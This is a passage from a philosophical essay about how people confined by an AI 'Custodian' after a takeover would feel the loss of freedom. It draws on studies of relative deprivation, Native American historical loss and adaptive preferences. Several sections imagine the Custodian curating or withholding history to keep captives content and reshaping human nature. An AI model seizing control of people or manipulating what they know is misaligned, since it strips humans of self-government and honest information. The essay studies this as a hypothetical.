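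Even that trend may come partly from the questions. Answers about the past and future were less consistent with each other than answers about other people, and inconsistent measures usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. The questions about the past and future also combined regret with fear of doing worse later, so the results can't isolate regret. One of the seven studies surveyed 991 Syrian refugees in Germany. Like captives, they had lost their old lives, but they lived among Germans who hadn't.

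*Direct evidence on income comparisons and their welfare effects* (Senik, 2007) analysed the answers of 11,876 people over 40 to a 2006 survey in 28 formerly communist countries. Respondents said whether their household lived better than it had around 1989, and whether they had done better in life than their parents, old schoolmates and former colleagues. Only 27 percent thought their household lived better, while 52 percent thought it lived worse. Life satisfaction was more strongly related to comparison with their own past living standard than to any other comparison, even though 17 years had passed.

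Happy people may give rosier answers to every question. Senik tried to account for this by looking at people who gave mixed answers, such as those who said they had done better than their colleagues but lived worse than in 1989. A generally cheerful person would have little reason to answer that way. Her method still can't fully separate the effect of comparison from that of hardship, since someone who lives worse than he used to may also have a cold flat.

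Respondents in these countries also lived among people who were better off. On a ladder from the poorest households to the richest, they put themselves on average at 5.6 out of 10 for 1989 and at 3.9 for 2006. Many evidently felt that others had overtaken them, which may have made the past look better. Captives would not have seen anyone overtake them, so their memories might hurt less than Senik's results suggest.

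Senik also found that falling short of a standard lowered satisfaction more than exceeding it raised satisfaction. If the same is true of captives, a better diet might not make up for a loss of freedom, even if they had once considered the two equally valuable. But some people would gain a great deal. A woman who had been sleeping in a doorway would have a warm room and a doctor, and might consider custody better than her past life in most respects.

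Captives could also compare humanity's position with its past. Smith and colleagues cite surveys in Mongolia and Russia in which people's comparisons of their group with its own past or future predicted how strongly they identified with their nation. In custody, the group would be humanity, which used to run the planet. Remembering this together might make captives angrier, but it might also strengthen their sense of belonging.

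Some captives would probably look back much more than others. *Adults have rather stable, yet domain-specific tendencies in social and temporal comparisons* describes a study in which people reported twice, four weeks apart, how often they made such comparisons in five areas of life, including their looks and their careers. People's habits were fairly stable but differed between areas. Freedom wasn't one of the five, so the study doesn't show whether someone who often thinks about how he used to look would also dwell on his lost freedom.

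### Imagining a different outcome

People can also feel deprived of something they have never had. Walker and Smith summarise a chapter in which the psychologists James Olson and Neal Roese treat social and temporal comparisons as two forms of counterfactual thinking, where people compare what they have with what they might have had. A prisoner can picture a life he might have had by thinking of his free brother or remembering his own past. If his brother were confined too, the prisoner would lose one example but could still think of others. A girl born in custody could look at a locked door and wonder what it would be like if someone opened it.

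What people imagine depends partly on what they have been led to expect. Walker and Smith mention the American urban riots of the 1960s, which followed economic and political gains for minorities. Those gains had raised expectations faster than conditions improved. A Custodian that gradually relaxed its rules might likewise make captives more resentful for a time, because someone who has just won the right to walk by the river may start to ask why he can't cross it.

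Captives who had lived through the takeover could imagine many ways it might have gone differently, such as if an engineer had noticed a warning or a government had acted a week earlier. According to *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*, imagining a better outcome can motivate people when they have a chance to do better next time, but doesn't benefit them when they can't change anything or the situation can't recur. A runner who has lost a race can change her training, but the captives would have no second chance to prevent the takeover.

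The same review cites a finding that people feel less intense emotion when they imagine how a past event might have gone than when they remember the past or think about the future. This suggests that freedom might be more painful to remember than to imagine. But the finding is about particular events, whereas never having been free would affect a person's whole life.

### Peoples who lost their land

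Native Americans lost land and self-government to European colonists, and researchers have asked their descendants how often they think about what their people lost. In 2004 the sociologist Les Whitbeck and colleagues published the Historical Loss Scale, which they based on discussions with elders on two reservations in the American Midwest. Research Connections' *Historical Loss Scale* quotes their explanation that they included a loss only if people had mentioned it at least twice. The scale lists 12 losses:

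- land, language, culture and traditional spiritual ways
- family ties broken by boarding schools, and families whom the government relocated
- self-respect, because of poor treatment by officials, and trust in white people, because of broken treaties
- the effects of alcoholism, and early deaths
- young people's respect for elders and for traditional ways

People say how often they think of each loss, from "never" to "several times a day". Whitbeck's team tried the scale on 143 parents, mostly women, from communities in the Midwest and Ontario. The table gives some of the results that IREACH's *Measuring the Burden of Historical Trauma* reports.

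| Loss | How often the parents thought about it |
|---|---|
| Effects of alcoholism | Almost half at least daily, two-thirds at least weekly |
| Respect for elders | Two-thirds at least weekly |
| People who died early | More than half at least weekly |
| Language | A third at least daily, more than half at least weekly |
| Trust, because of broken treaties | Almost a quarter at least daily |
| Land | Three-quarters at least yearly |

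These parents were between 28 and 59 years old, so they hadn't seen the colonists take the land, but most of them thought about it. They thought more often about alcoholism and other harms still going on around them. A third said they sometimes felt that the past losses were happening again.

Captives might think less about what their ancestors had lost if the Custodian prevented harms of this kind. But confinement itself would continue every day, as alcoholism did in these communities, and could keep reminding them of that loss. The scale also doesn't directly measure loss of self-government, the loss most like the one captives would have suffered.

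The parents felt angry and sad about their people's losses, and fewer than one in five said they never felt either. *A psychometric analysis of the adapted historical loss scale* reports a similar pattern among Native Hawaiian adults, whose average scores were 2.6 for anger, 2.5 for sadness and 1.9 for shame. Thinking about a collective loss thus seems more like relative deprivation than stigma. Captives might be angry about what happened to humanity without being ashamed of it.

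Depression might lead people to dwell on historical losses. Whitbeck (2009) examined this in 459 Indigenous adolescents aged 11 to 13. Perceived loss and depression were related but distinct, and loss still predicted depressive symptoms after adjustment for family circumstances, discrimination and recent misfortunes. Armenta, Whitbeck and Habecker (2016), in *The Historical Loss Scale*, used interviews from four points in adolescence, starting with 636 young people with an average age of 12. Those who thought about the losses more often tended to become more anxious later, but those who were more anxious didn't later think about the losses more. That order makes it more likely that the thoughts contributed to the anxiety, although something else, such as discrimination, could have increased both.

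None of this research isolates the effect of memory, because free outsiders were present throughout. Four of the 12 losses on the scale explicitly involve how the government, its schools or white people treated Native Americans. Someone who thinks about his people's lost land may also drive past the farms that now occupy it. The theory of historical trauma, as Brown-Rice explains it, holds that one generation's reactions reach the next partly through prejudice and discrimination. Whitbeck's adjustment for discrimination helps, but it can't remove the effect of an adolescent knowing that other people live better on land that used to be his people's. Under universal custody, nobody else would be enjoying what humanity had lost, unless captives saw the Custodian as doing so.

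### Three generations of captives

Adults who entered custody would remember being free. Senik's survey suggests that people can still mind a loss after 17 years, but other research suggests that they adapt to much of what happens to them. She cites an estimate that about 60 percent of the satisfaction people get from a higher income disappears because they start to want more. If wants shrank equally after a loss, captives would eventually recover more than half of the satisfaction they had lost. However, the estimate concerns gains in income, and Senik finds that people mind shortfalls more than they enjoy successes, so it may not apply equally to losses. No study has followed people who, together with everyone they knew, permanently lost their freedom.

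Children born in confinement would know about freedom from their parents. In Whitbeck's 2009 study, adolescents reported thinking about historical losses every day at rates similar to their female caretakers. IREACH reports that some thought about them more often than their parents did, although more children than adults never thought about them. People can therefore care about a loss they didn't experience. But these adolescents' parents hadn't experienced the losses either, so the study doesn't show how much of this concern passes from people who remember freedom to people who have only heard about it.

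Young children may also have more immediate concerns. Walker and Smith summarise a study of children's accounts of quarrels with their siblings, in which the children mostly compared themselves with each other and seldom with the past. A boy born in custody might care less about the beaches his mother describes than about his sister's larger slice of cake. The beaches might interest him more as a teenager, when he started to ask why he couldn't visit them.

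People born a century later would know freedom only from records and family stories. The Native American studies are the closest to this situation, and they don't suggest that the memory must fade. IREACH describes a 2013 survey by Cindy Ehlers and colleagues of 306 people aged 18 to 70 on eight reservations in California. People under 30 and over 30 had very similar scores. Because the survey compared age groups at one time, it can't show whether people of all ages thought about the losses more often fifty years earlier.

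The memory is also stronger in some places than in others. The Californians thought about their losses less often than the people in the Midwest, and those who identified more strongly with the Native American way of life thought about them more. Communities had also kept some of the languages and traditions whose loss they mourned. Later captives might have no comparable community connecting them to life before custody. They might regard free humans much as people today regard medieval peasants, as ancestors whose lives were interesting but had little to do with their own.

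Eventually there might be people who had never heard that humans were once free. They couldn't compare their lives with that past, so they wouldn't resent losing it. Goffman similarly supposed that an orphan who had never had a home world would feel no tension between it and the institution. Nobody has measured how such people would feel about freedom, and a survey would have trouble doing so because they would learn from the questions that humans had once been free. They could still be bored or want to see what was behind the wall, since neither depends on knowing about the past.

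### What the Custodian lets people know

Both time and the Custodian would affect how long the memory of freedom lasted. Armenta and colleagues point out that knowing a loss occurred is enough for people to think about it and be affected by it. A Custodian that wanted contented captives would therefore have a reason to control what they knew.

Deleting the archives alone would not end comparison with remembered freedom, because people who remembered it would tell their grandchildren. Stopping them would require raising children apart from their families or punishing people for talking. Either policy would cause new suffering unrelated to comparison, and so increase *B′*. It would be easier to wait until everyone who remembered freedom had died.

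A less drastic method would be to choose what the records emphasised. The Custodian could truthfully tell captives about wars, famines and the diseases that used to kill children, and leave out most of the rest. Captives might then compare their lives favourably with the past. This kind of influence is possible because people remember their group's history differently. *The malleability of collective memories* (Caron‐Diotte, de la Sablonnière and Sadykova, 2022), a study of Kyrgyzstan a year after its Tulip Revolution, notes that such memories differ between generations and between individuals.

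But secrecy might make resentment worse. Runciman allowed that people can feel deprived because of a false belief. Captives without reliable records might imagine that everyone before custody lived by the sea and never had to work. An accurate archive would also show them ordinary burdens such as commuting and paying taxes. The Custodian might have to choose between letting captives miss the old world as it was and letting them imagine and miss a better one.

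### Whether people who feel less deprived have lost less

Suppose that after a hundred years most captives say they are happy and have no wish to leave. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, discusses such adaptive preferences, in which people's wants shrink to fit what is available. The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that people who have long been poor may learn to want little and take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure of their satisfaction can conceal how badly off they are. By this reasoning, the captives' contentment would be poor evidence that they had lost little.

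But almost everyone adjusts to what is possible. A woman who gives up hope of dancing professionally may come to love teaching, and it would be silly to tell her she doesn't really love it. The objection is stronger for people born in custody, who never wanted more to begin with. If their happiness doesn't count because circumstances shaped it, it is hard to see why a free person's should, since circumstances shaped that too.

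One possible test is whether captives would still prefer custody after trying something else. The Custodian could open the gates for a year and see who came back. If it refused, captives would have reason to doubt that their contentment proved much. The test would be imperfect because long confinement can make freedom harder to use, as it seems to have done for some residents of Kalaupapa.

Thomas Nagel's essay "Death" (1970) addresses another reason for thinking captives had lost little, that everyone would be in the same position. Nagel argued that death is bad because it deprives people of the good things in life, even if they never experience the deprivation. He thought it could be a misfortune even though everyone must die. If all humans were certain to die after six months of agony, he wrote, the inevitability would not make the prospect any less unpleasant, and he asked why a deprivation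 should be different. By the same reasoning, captivity would be just as much a misfortune if everyone were captive.

The best objection is that agony is bad in itself, whereas a deprivation depends on what people might otherwise have had. We do not consider anyone unfortunate for lacking wings or not living ten thousand years. Nagel recognised this difficulty and raised the possibility that a missed good is a misfortune only if people could naturally have hoped for it. The first captives could have hoped to stay free, since many of them were free before their confinement. Freedom would also be possible for their distant descendants, though they might seem more like people without wings. Humans cannot have wings, but the Custodian could release the descendants and would keep choosing not to.

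Jeff McMahan discusses another standard in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), by which someone is unfortunate if his life goes badly compared with what is normal for his species. This would explain why people consider a child with a severe cognitive impairment unfortunate but not a dog with similar mental abilities. If "normal" means average, though, universal custody would change the standard. Captives would be unfortunate while most humans were free but would gradually stop being unfortunate once everyone was confined, so a Custodian could end their misfortune by confining everyone else.

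McMahan criticises the species-norm account, partly with the example of a chimpanzee that acquires abilities like a human child's and then loses them. The chimpanzee seems unfortunate even though it is again normal for its species, which is a good reason to reject the average as the standard. The first captives would also have lost freedom they once had, whatever later became normal for humans. This argument is less useful for people born in custody, who would never have had any freedom to lose.

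A defender of the species norm could base it on what humans are capable of. People born in a compound would still have the capacity to travel, choose their work and govern themselves, so a life that prevented all of this could be a misfortune even if no human had lived differently for centuries. But the Custodian might also change human nature, like the AI Yudkowsky and Soares imagined editing people to suit its taste. If it eventually produced humans who could neither want freedom nor use it, confinement wouldn't be a misfortune for them by this standard either, and any complaint would have to be about the decision to make them that way.
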